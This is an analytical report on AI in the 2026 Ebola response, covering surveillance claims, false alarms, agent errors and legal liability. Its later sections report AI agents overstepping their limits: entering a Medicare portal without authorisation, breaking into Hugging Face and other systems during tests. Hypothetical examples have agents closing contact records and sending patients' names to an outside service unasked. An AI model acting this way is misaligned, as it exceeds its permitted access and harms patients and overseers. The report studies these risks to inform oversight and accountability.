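This was a harsh test. Journalists may write little about seasonal flu until hospitals fill up, but they would probably report a cluster of people bleeding to death sooner. EIOS users also read the articles rather than just count them. Still, the study shows that a system can find most epidemics but few of them early.

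Performance also varied widely between countries, partly with the number of reports available and the country's level of development. WHO's list of EIOS publications includes a study of the system's impact on early detection in the Americas, but even a good result there would therefore be weak evidence about Ituri, where far less news reaches the internet.

WHO's website also carries a testimonial from Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health, which uses EIOS. He says that information found through EIOS now leads to roughly 10% to 15% of the official reports of exceptional animal health events that the organisation receives. That figure is encouraging, but it measures how often EIOS contributes, and some of those events might have reached the organisation a few days later without it. Nobody independent appears to have checked how many.

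### The claims made for AI in 2026

People close to the tools supplied all four of the main claims about time or foresight in the Ebola response.

| Claim | Who made it | Compared with | Known independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDX gave an 80% probability of spread to Uganda on 15 May | WHO Foundation | Later laboratory results in Uganda | None |
| Detection time fell from seven days to two | WHO Africa's Etien Luc Koua, in ICT&health | An earlier detection time | None |
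| A situation report takes an hour instead of a day | WHO Africa's Marie Roseline Belizaire, in Antena 3 | Reports written the old way | None |
| An outbreak would occur within six months of 20 April | The maker of LOVS, in Apolitical | Laboratory confirmation in the DRC | None |

PDX's warning came too late to predict the first spread to Uganda. A 59-year-old Congolese man had already sought care in western Uganda and had been in a Kampala hospital since 11 May. A second patient, a woman from Bunia, had reached Kampala by the day of the warning. The laboratory results confirmed infections that had crossed the border before PDX issued the warning, though the WHO Foundation says they showed the signal "had proved its strength".

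The warning could still have helped Uganda prepare for later arrivals. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebration, which draws large numbers of travellers, and this may well have prevented infections, but by the foundation's own account the postponement followed the laboratory results. In its appeal, the foundation also claims that the AI warning enabled Uganda to "identify cases", which doesn't fit the fact that the first patient had been in hospital for four days. When Africa CDC and WHO praised Uganda for ending its outbreak, in a release carried by allAfrica, they credited health workers, communities, early detection and rapid contact tracing, and did not mention PDX in the passage on Uganda.

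Even if the 80% figure had come a week earlier, a single forecast would be weak evidence of the platform's accuracy. An outbreak beside a busy border is likely to cross it, and an experienced epidemiologist might have given a similar number. Judging PDX would require all its forecasts, including those for countries that Ebola didn't reach. If the platform is well calibrated, about eight in ten of its 80% forecasts should come true.

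The fall in detection time from seven days to two would be very valuable if it were real and due to AI. Its meaning depends on when the count starts. Detecting the 2026 outbreak took months longer than two days, counting from when the first person fell ill. If the count starts when a rumour appears in the news, the figure leaves out most of the delay.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement is due to AI. In the same interview with ICT&health, Koua says 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region use EIOS, but he also describes a phone-based system for managing alerts and a shared database that shows new laboratory results the same day. RTI International's *Ebola official government surveillance and response system activated in DRC* (2026) describes a platform that combines case, contact, laboratory and community data in a single view. RTI doesn't claim the platform uses AI.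 Ordinary databases like these could account for much of the improvement.

The claim about situation reports is easier to believe, because language models summarise documents well. It comes from a senior official whose office took part in the work, so she knows the task but isn't neutral. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that measures how long a set of reports took, including the time people spent checking them, and how many errors they contained. Anthropic's writing on *agents in biology* concerns a different task, retrieving viral gene sequences from databases.

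If the claim is accurate and a day means eight working hours, a team that writes one report a day would save seven hours each time, or 630 hours over 90 days. That is about 79 working days for one person. The saving would help an understaffed office, but it would shorten the epidemic only if officials acted on the reports sooner or staff used the time to find or isolate patients. According to Antena 3, the analysis also identified possible hotspots, which let the authorities send supplies early. The dates of those shipments, and of similar shipments made without the model, would be much better evidence than the hours saved on reports.

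### Was the LOVS forecast impressive?

On 20 April, the LOVS prototype predicted at least one new laboratory-confirmed filovirus spillover in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. Filoviruses include the Ebola and Marburg viruses, and a spillover is an infection that passes from an animal to a person. The laboratory confirmed Ebola in the DRC 24 days later.

Such outbreaks are common enough that the forecast needed little skill. The DRC has had 17 Ebola outbreaks since 1976. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa declared at least one new Ebola or Marburg outbreak in eight of the ten half-years from 2021 to 2025. The exceptions were the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. Excluding outbreaks that scientists traced to survivors of earlier ones rather than to new spillovers leaves seven half-years. Someone with a list of past outbreaks and no software could therefore have given a probability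 of 70% or 80%.

The forecast also did not specify a country, so no ministry could have used it to decide where to send a team. The virus was already spreading among people in Ituri when the prototype made its prediction.

The later LOVS forecasts are more informative because the maker published them with fixed dates and scored them against official data. On 22 June the tool forecast more than 1,965 confirmed cases and at least 988 deaths by 19 July. The official figures were 2,423 and 967, so the case forecast was correct and the death forecast narrowly missed. Apolitical reports both results, which is better practice than in the other three claims. But two forecasts are far too few to establish accuracy, and nobody has compared them with a simple projection of the existing trend.

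The maker also says LOVS identified most of the priorities in UNICEF's updated response plan about six weeks before UNICEF published it. The tool's analysis had gone to UNICEF in June, so it may have influenced the plan. UNICEF's staff may also have reached the same conclusions from the same public documents and been acting on them for weeks before publication. A better test would be what UNICEF did earlier because of LOVS.

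Research on newer systems doesn't answer this question either. Wattamwar and Akwafuo (2026), in *ARIES*, describe a group of AI agents that search WHO notices, CDC data and medical papers. They gave several versions of the system a question about mpox and compared the answers by length and number of sources. One version wrote 323 words with three sources, while another wrote 2,962 words with 20. A longer report might even slow an official down. The paper concludes that the system is faster than manual work, but its results include no timing of a human analyst and no count of outbreaks found.

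### Why the outbreak was found late

The laboratory delay is the easiest to explain, because GeneXpert detects the Zaire species of Ebola virus but misses Bundibugyo. According to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), tests that cover the whole filovirus family later found Bundibugyo in samples that had tested negative in Bunia, but those tests were available mostly in reference laboratories.

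Relying on GeneXpert, the test that failed, was understandable. According to the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026), 15 of the DRC's 16 earlier outbreaks involved the Zaire species. A health ministry stocking its provincial laboratories for the most likely species would have bought that test.

The previous year's outbreak in Bulape, caused by a virus that GeneXpert could detect, gives a rough idea of how much time was lost this way. WHO Africa's *Ebola External Situation Report 01* (2025) states that the first known patient fell ill on 10 August 2025, and *Watching Brief*, a report in the journal Global Biosecurity, dates the ministry's notification of WHO to 1 September. The table uses 5 May as the date of the 2026 alert.

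| Interval | Bulape, 2025 | Ituri, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill to WHO hears of it | 22 days | 10 days |
| WHO hears of it to declaration | 3 days | 10 days |

The second interval was a week longer in 2026. The wrong test probably explains part of that. The two places also differ in many ways, and distance and insecurity may explain some of the rest. With cases doubling every 14 days, a week's delay means about 41% more cases when control begins.

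A language model might have helped a little here. If a technician in Bunia had asked a good model why patients with such symptoms were testing negative, the technician could have learned that GeneXpert misses Bundibugyo. An experienced virologist could have explained this by phone. Either way, someone would still have had to get the samples to a laboratory with a different test.

The 2026 response was slower than the first row of the table suggests, because the virus had been spreading long before the first known patient fell ill. *Real-Time Evolutionary Surveillance* (Pond and Nektrutenko, 2026) reports an estimate, based on viral genomes, that the common ancestor of the sampled viruses dates from between 1 and 15 March. That implies about two months of undetected spread, and WHO's Africa director put the start even earlier, in February. The dates remain rough because scientists have sequenced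 few samples and collected them unevenly across the region, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists.

The first laboratory results also suggest that the virus had been spreading long before it was detected. Partners In Health's *The First Outbreak of the Post-USAID Era* reports that 13 of the first 20 samples were positive. The suspected first case was a nurse in Bunia, and a first case in a nurse usually means that the disease has already been spreading among patients and staff.

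An earlier signal during this silent period could have made a large difference. If cases double every 14 days, responders who act eight weeks sooner face a sixteenth as many. By 18 May the authorities had counted 74 suspected deaths in Mongbwalu alone, and somebody had quite possibly discussed some of them on local radio weeks before. If so, a system that transcribed and searched those broadcasts might have raised the alarm. But if families and clinics thought the dead had malaria or typhoid and nobody said anything unusual in public, there was nothing for the system to find. No published account seems to settle which was the case.

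Most of the delay after the declaration had little to do with a missing surveillance signal. In August, Médecins Sans Frontières said the response was not reaching communities quickly enough to break chains of infection, according to AP's *WHO Chief Says Ebola Outbreak is Outpacing Response as Aid Workers Strike* (2026). A man in Bunia blamed a strike by health workers for the deaths of his two brothers. In mid-November, two-thirds of confirmed deaths were still happening in communities instead of treatment centres, although the DRC had gone from two laboratories to more than two dozen, according to a joint UN and Africa CDC statement carried by allAfrica.

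Patients abroad also went unrecognised, months after the outbreak became world news. Health Policy Watch reports that a woman who had flown into Nigeria developed symptoms on 7 October and entered hospital two days later, but was not diagnosed until 20 October. A man who died of Ebola in Kenya had passed several airport health screenings, one of them two days before his death. These countries had already been warned that Ebola might spread, but they still needed a nurse or border officer to suspect it in a particular person and order the right test.

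AI could conceivably also help with diagnosis, for instance by prompting a clinician to ask about travel. But such a tool would not be surveillance, and its effect would need separate evidence.

### What two hundred false alarms cost

Real outbreaks are rare among signals, so even an accurate system mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 signals are real outbreaks, and the system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would detect 9 or 10 outbreaks and raise about 200 false alarms.

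- Real outbreaks flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- Share of flagged signals that are real: 9.5 / 209.3 ≈ 4.5%

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, even though only about one flag in 22 is real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the flags are followed up. If an analyst would otherwise have to read all 10,000 signals, cutting the number to about 209 is well worth missing half an outbreak on average. Checking each flag with a 15-minute phone call would take about 52 hours, which a small team could manage in a few days. The system is much harder to justify if people have to go out on motorbikes to check every flag. The Congolese teams investigated 77 alerts on 21 May, so 209 more would occupy them for almost three days. If the flags arrived together and the teams took them in random order, the average real outbreak would wait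 more than a day behind false ones, which would cancel out the benefit of an AI system that spotted the signal one day sooner.

Making the system more sensitive quickly increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of real outbreaks caught from 95% to 99%, but doubles the share of ordinary signals wrongly flagged from 2% to 4%. That finds 0.4 more outbreaks and adds about 200 false alarms, or 500 for each extra outbreak. This could still be worthwhile for a disease as dangerous as Ebola, provided the first check is a phone call. At the original sensitivity, half of all flags would be real only if the system wrongly flagged about one ordinary signal in a thousand.

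The 95% sensitivity figure is also probably too high for the outbreaks that matter most. Developers measure it on past outbreaks, and most of the DRC's Ebola outbreaks were of the Zaire species, described in familiar terms and widely covered in the press. A rare virus that clinics mistake for malaria may not resemble those examples.

### A study that would settle the question

The cheapest useful study would test an AI system on data from the months before the 2026 outbreak. Researchers would collect archived news, social media posts and radio recordings from Ituri between February and May, then feed them to the system one day at a time. They would need a model trained before 2026, since a newer one might recognise the outbreak from its training data. They would also have to set the alarm threshold beforehand and include provinces without an outbreak, to count false alarms. If the archive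 contained no mention of unusual deaths before May, a system reading these sources could not have detected the outbreak earlier.

Replaying data from past outbreaks can show that an AI system could have raised an alarm, but not that anyone would have acted on it. Health ministries could test this with a randomised trial. Every district would eventually receive the system, in an order drawn by lot, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison. All districts would need the same number of staff, or the trial might measure the benefit of extra people. Researchers would record when the first patient fell ill, when someone raised a signal, when the laboratory confirmed it and when a team isolated the first patient. They would then compare cases, deaths and hours spent on false alarms.

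Ebola is too rare for such a trial, but measles and cholera are common enough. The WHO Foundation said in June that WHO was dealing with more than 90 outbreaks in Africa. If detection times have a standard deviation of 15 days, which is only a guess, a simple comparison would need about 144 outbreaks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-day gain. A trial by district would need more, because outbreaks in the same district tend to resemble one another, and would probably take several years and involve several countries. By then the developer would have replaced the model, so the trial would have to test a way of using such models as well as one version.

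A smaller study could test the claim about situation reports. For a month, an emergency operations centre could toss a coin each morning to decide whether staff draft that day's report with or without the model. One person would time the work, including the checking, and another, who didn't know which method the staff had used, would count the errors.

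## Can unexpected behaviour be foreseen, noticed and stopped?

Counting the errors in situation reports only works for errors that somebody recognises. Some of what an AI system gets wrong looks normal, and some of it has already taken effect by the time anyone looks. In outbreak work, unexpected behaviour comes in three kinds:

- Silent error: the output is wrong but looks fine. A summary gives 11 new cases for a health zone that had 17.
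- Changed performance: a model that passed its tests does worse after an update, or on data unlike the test data. It starts misreading the dates on one district's forms.
- Action beyond the task: an agent does something nobody asked for. Told to count overdue visits, it closes the entries of contacts whom the teams couldn't find.

### The missing Ebola sequences

After laboratories in the DRC and Uganda sequenced the first viruses of the 2026 outbreak, scientists needed to compare them with older Ebola genomes, partly to check that existing tests would still work. Many of the older genomes are in NCBI Virus, a public American database. If someone collects the wrong set, the mistake affects every later step of the analysis.

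In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), Nasri, Gurev and colleagues tested whether AI agents could collect viral sequence data. They wrote 120 requests covering 40 pathogens and worked out the right number of sequences for each by hand. They then gave each request three times to each of six agents, and counted an answer as correct only if the number matched exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with 16.9% correct, and GPT-5.5 did best, with 91.3%.

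One request, about the West African Ebola epidemic, was for nearly complete genomes of the Zaire species from human samples taken in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014. The correct number was 266. Luebbert (2026) reports in *Paving the way for agents in biology*, an essay published by Anthropic, that Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences (about 40%) the first time, 15 (about 6%) the second and 5 (about 2%) the third.

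Her colleagues then used each set to estimate when the sampled viruses last shared an ancestor, which gives a rough date for the start of an outbreak. The set collected by hand gave January 2014. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which is clearly implausible. The set of 106 lacked the sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began, and gave April 2014. This error was more dangerous because the date looked plausible, and investigators who trusted it would have started looking for the first patients about three months too late.

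The remedy was an ordinary program, gget virus, which applies the same filters in the same way every time. When the researchers told the agents to use it, all six got at least 90% of the answers right. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose to 92.8% and GPT-5.5's to 99.7%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when agents filtered a correct download again and made a mistake.

The researchers were testing their own tool, and one of them works for Anthropic, although Anthropic's model, Claude Sonnet 4, came last. That model was also old by then. Luebbert thinks agents may soon manage such searches without help. Her percentages should not be applied to field notes or contact lists, but the basic fix would work there too. A ministry can count the cases with an ordinary database query and have the model write the sentences around the numbers.

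The results also show that asking a model the same question again, a common check, can miss its errors. This check would have exposed Claude Sonnet 4 at once, but GPT-5.5 gave almost identical answers each time, so most of its errors must have recurred in much the same form on every run. As models become more consistent, people will need to check their answers against the source instead.

### New versions and unfamiliar data

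Another of the 120 requests was for certain influenza sequences from Korea. Three sequences matched, but their location field was empty and their region field contained only "Asia". "Korea" appeared in the name of the virus. An agent that searched only the location field would have missed all three.

Field records are likely to be full of irregular entries. One clerk writes the village in the comments column, and another spells the health zone differently from everyone else. A model can pass a test on tidy records and then drop these patients without warning. When a new district joins the response with its own forms, nobody will announce it.

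An update can also change how closely a model follows instructions. On its own, GPT-5.2-pro got 67.1% of the virus requests right, about four times Claude Sonnet 4's share. But when the researchers told both models to use gget virus, GPT-5.2-pro used something else in 25 of its 360 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in two. These models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of an update, but an update could similarly give the ministry a more capable model that is less likely to follow its procedure.

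Everyday use may not reveal that an update has made the system less reliable. Suppose a reviewer finds one serious error a month on average, and a new version doubles the rate. A month with two errors would be weak evidence of the change, because even at the old rate about one month in four would have two or more by chance. Repeating the approval tests after each update would reveal more.

### The Medicare breach

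In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal agent a research question about public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. It read non-public statistics and internal files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government gave to parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

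OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. The case matters mostly because the people who needed to know found out so late.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past runs | 54 |
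| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals directorate | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It also emailed the notice to a public mailbox meant for outside researchers who find security flaws.

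The government was slow too. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and then took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for AI and cyber security. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said OpenAI now watches its models live during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unplanned way. He said this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That would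 be much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case and the company's own account.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has so far agreed only to consider such a rule and has set no start date. It also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and it expects to put its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

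Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The task that led to all this was an ordinary question about medicine spending. An epidemiologist might ask an agent something similar, such as how many people a province's hospitals admitted with malaria last month.

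### How often this happens and who notices

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a report of its own on 4 August. The law firm Sibenco counted four disclosures in two weeks about the cyber risks of agents. In September OpenAI revealed six more instances of misaligned behaviour by agents, according to ITPro.

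This evidence isn't enough to estimate how often such breaches happen. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so the breaches it found were extremely rare per run, but nobody knows how many it missed. Most of the known cases also happened in companies' own tests. A ministry that runs a public model a few times a day would probably never see an agent break into another organisation's server. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

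The record on detection is worse. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by a rival laboratory, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach, and OpenAI found it only because it had kept its records and later searched them.

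An alarm for unplanned internet use would also miss the error most likely to hurt someone in Ituri, which is an agent closing the wrong entries in a contact list it is allowed to edit. Someone has to compare the list with the paper forms to notice the error.

The power to stop an agent is of limited use because an agent works quickly. At one change a second, it would get through Ituri's list of 1,603 contacts in 27 minutes, so a duty officer who took half an hour to find a laptop and a signal would be too late. Limits on what the agent's account can change are more useful because they apply even when everyone is asleep.

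### Was the harm foreseeable?

Negligence law in many countries asks whether a careful person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the harm. After the events of 2026, a lawyer could argue either that the harm was foreseeable or that it was not.

The argument that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour relies on the details of the particular act. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a question about medicine spending would end with a test file on a government server, and even Hugging Face misread what was happening to it. In August the Australian AI Safety Institute published research on agents that interact across organisations, and warned of risks that "no single organisation can fully see, control or manage on its own". A ministry in Kinshasa could reasonably argue that it could not have been expected to see those risks either.

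A published warning makes it harder to plead ignorance. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Luebbert's essay on silent errors came out in June, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to monitor their agents, log their actions, set explicit limits on what they do alone, and be able to halt them. Anyone who now gives an agent access to patient records has been warned that agents make plausible-looking mistakes and sometimes exceed their task.

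English common law, which has strongly influenced Uganda's, mostly favours the second argument. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. By the same reasoning, an approver need not foresee that an agent will merge the records of two women with the same name, only that an agent with write access may lose track of a contact.

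Even if every harm is foreseeable in general terms, whoever deploys a system would not have to pay for all the harm it did, because negligence law requires only reasonable precautions. When people know the general risk but can't predict the act, the duty of care consists mainly of precautions that work without a prediction, such as narrow permissions, logs, and checks against the original records. A ministry that took these precautions would have a good defence if the system still failed in a bizarre way. The strangeness of the failure would be a poor defence for a ministry that had given an agent unrestricted access to the contact list and kept no log. The "failure to prevent" offence suggested in the Australian review would similarly punish a company whose model did harm if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

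What counts as reasonable also depends on how long checking takes and how many errors it prevents. Suppose a person needs two minutes to check each merge that an agent proposes, so 1,000 checks take about 33 hours. If one merge in 50 is wrong, checking prevents 20 errors, each of which could leave a sick person unvisited. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it prevents only one, and the checker might do more good visiting contacts. The duty to check is strongest in the first weeks, because nobody yet knows which error rate is closer to the true one.

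Courts also judge people by what they could have known at the time. When the agent entered the Medicare portal in June, the break-in at Hugging Face hadn't happened and the signals directorate hadn't issued its July advice. OpenAI therefore has a better excuse than any company would have for the same event in December.

A developer's private knowledge can make its duty more specific. In IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams says that OpenAI missed activity involving a system it had already identified as a main target for agents, and calls this "nothing short of negligence". This is a practitioner's opinion, and no court has ruled on it, but his reasoning is sound. A company that has seen its agents pursue a particular target should monitor it. A health ministry hasn't seen the company's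 tests, so it can't take the same precaution unless the company tells it about them.

### Who has to report an incident

The main reporting rules send the news to regulators in rich countries or to the paying customer.

| Source of the duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, usually the company that built the system | The authority of the EU country where the incident happened | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread legal infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
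| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Typical commercial contract | The supplier | The customer | Usually without undue delay, for breaches of the customer's data |

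These duties cover less than they appear to in the table. The EU's rule for high-risk systems will have no practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed duties begin. It defines a serious incident fairly broadly, including a death that a system causes indirectly, so it could cover a patient who died after a faulty program left them off a list. But the rule applies only to high-risk systems, and most surveillance tools do not count as high-risk.

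California's definition is narrower. It covers a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars' damage), and a few other cases. A wrong figure in a situation report would hardly count as a loss of control, even if people died because of it. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably didn't have to be reported under either law. In Australia, disclosure is still voluntary for companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

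A health ministry in Kinshasa might never be told about an incident. The EU rule for high-risk systems gives the company no authority to report to if the incident happens in Ituri, because Ituri is outside the EU. The AI Office and the Californian office may receive reports about a model that the ministry uses, but neither has a duty to pass them on to a foreign government. A contract helps only the customer, which may be a software firm or a UN agency instead of the ministry whose records are at risk. Ugandan law does require anyone who holds personal data to notify the country's data protection authority immediately if they believe an unauthorised person has obtained it, but this doesn't cover a model that gets the numbers wrong.

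Software companies have no duty under the International Health Regulations to report faults to WHO. WHO circulates alerts about falsified medicines, but it has no known equivalent for surveillance software. It would learn of a fault if it were the customer, or if a company or ministry chose to report it.

The deadlines are also too long for an epidemic. With cases doubling every 14 days, a report on day 15 arrives after the outbreak has doubled. The 84 days in the Medicare case would cover four 21-day follow-up periods, so contacts an agent dropped could have fallen ill and infected others long before anyone told the ministry.

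A ministry or WHO can fix much of this in its own agreement with the developer, whether or not it pays for the model. The agreement should set a deadline in hours and name a person to telephone. The Medicare email waited a day and a half in a mailbox that staff checked daily, and a provincial health office may not have such a mailbox. The agreement should also cover faults that the developer finds elsewhere in the same version of the model, since a problem found in Sydney could be affecting a contact list in Bunia.

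Developers would reasonably object that warning every customer about each of a model's many small faults would bury the important notices, so the agreement could limit notices to faults that affect the approved task, such as misread dates or unrequested changes to records. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse to give any notices, because both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

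## Who is liable when a government deploys the system

Liability law works best for people with physical injuries. A false alarm from a surveillance system mostly causes people to lose money or privacy, and claims for those losses are much weaker. When a government runs the system, its own decisions also come between the software's mistake and the harm, so each possible defendant can blame another.

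No country seems to have special liability rules for outbreak software. Johnson, in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*, reports that legal responsibility was a central question at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, but he mentions no proposed rule. Injured people must therefore rely on the general law of their own country.

### A false cluster and 31 names

Suppose a health ministry near an Ebola outbreak lets an AI agent tidy its case database. A foreign developer supplies the model, and a software firm, the integrator, has connected it to the database and several online services.

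Two villages 40 kilometres apart have almost the same name. The agent merges their records, so four suspected cases in one village and five in the other become a cluster of nine. The ministry closes the market in the village where the cluster appears to be, along with a nearby border post. Ten days later a visiting team discovers the mistake. By then 200 traders have lost an average of $6 a day each, or $12,000 in total, and the ministry has spent $20,000 on its emergency response.

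Without being asked, the agent has also sent the names of 31 suspected patients to an online mapping service to find out where they live.

### What the traders, the patients and the ministry must prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant acted carelessly, and that the carelessness caused damage of a kind the law compensates. In a product claim, they have to prove a defect instead of carelessness.

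The traders would most obviously sue the ministry. Closing the market for a day or two was probably reasonable, with Ebola nearby and nine suspected cases apparently in one village. Keeping it closed for ten days without sending anyone to check the cases is harder to defend. If a careful ministry would have found the mistake in two days, its carelessness cost the traders eight days' income, or $9,600. The ministry's best defence on causation is that it would have closed the market anyway because of the four suspected cases that really were there.

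The kind of damage is a bigger obstacle in English common law. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), the court assumed that a laboratory had carelessly let a cattle virus escape. Officials closed two livestock markets, and auctioneers sued for their lost business. The court rejected the claim because the laboratory owed a duty to the owners of cattle that might catch the disease, but none to people who lost only income. The traders in the closed market are in much the same position as the auctioneers.

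They would do even worse against the developer. They have no dealings with it, and it would argue that the ministry's decision caused their loss. They would also need expert evidence about a model they have never used. Johnson quotes Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni as telling the Geneva meeting that very few lawyers can understand exactly what goes on inside such systems. The integrator's conduct is easier to criticise, because it let the agent merge entries without human approval, but they would still face the problem of claiming for lost income.

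The patients have a better argument about duty, since a ministry that holds health records must keep them confidential. The integrator left open a connection to an outside service that the task didn't need. A claim against the developer would need evidence that it knew its agents might disclose names this way and neither prevented it nor warned its customers.

For the patients too, the difficult part is proving damage. If the mapping service deleted the names without anyone reading them, the patients may have suffered only worry. If a neighbour burned down a patient's house, the patient would have to show that the neighbour learned of the illness through the leak. That would be hard, because half the village may have seen the ambulance.

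The ministry could also sue to recover the $20,000. Its claim against the integrator would depend on whether the firm had promised to distinguish similar place names, or at least to use reasonable skill. Its claim against the developer would depend mainly on their contract, if they have one. Either company would reply that the ministry could have avoided most of the loss by phoning the village.

### If the ministry were in the European Union

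The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires EU countries to let injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. The directive, numbered 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Rules from 1985 still apply to products placed on the market earlier.

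Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the ministry's laptop or on the developer's servers. A company that gives software away in the course of a commercial activity can still be liable, so donating credits wouldn't protect a developer. The directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied non-commercially.

The claimant has to show a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In our case the integrator would probably count as the manufacturer of the finished agent and the developer as the manufacturer of a component. If the model's defect made the agent defective, an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. The ministry's failure to check would not reduce what the companies owed that person. The ministry would normally be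 only a user, so people would have to sue it under other law.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the model began confusing similar village names only after an update in March, the developer would still be liable. A substantial modification can also reset the date on which the product counts as having been put on the market, even if the modification results from the system's own continuous learning. An update in 2027 could therefore bring a model from 2025 under the new directive.

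The rules on evidence would help people who know very little about AI. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which might include logs and test results. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

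The most important defence for unexpected behaviour is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The company must prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect, so its own ignorance is no excuse. EU countries may remove the defence for particular types of product in the public interest. After the warnings published in 2026, the defence would probably fail for an agent that exceeded its task, though it might succeed for a more obscure flaw.

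The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also wrote in the directive's explanatory recitals that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" for resulting harm. This is in tension with a defence for undiscoverable defects, and courts will have to work out how to reconcile the two.

However, the directive compensates only certain losses, and most of the losses in our case don't qualify. The last two rows of the table add injuries that the same errors could easily cause.

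| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The traders' lost income | No | It is pure economic loss |
| Fish that rotted while the market was closed | No | The traders used it only for business |
| The ministry's $20,000 | No | Only natural persons can claim |
| The disclosure of 31 names | Not by itself | Privacy breaches fall under other laws |
| A patient's depression after the leak | Possibly | Medically recognised psychological harm counts |
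| The death of a contact whom the agent dropped from the list | Yes, if the defect caused it | Death and personal injury count |

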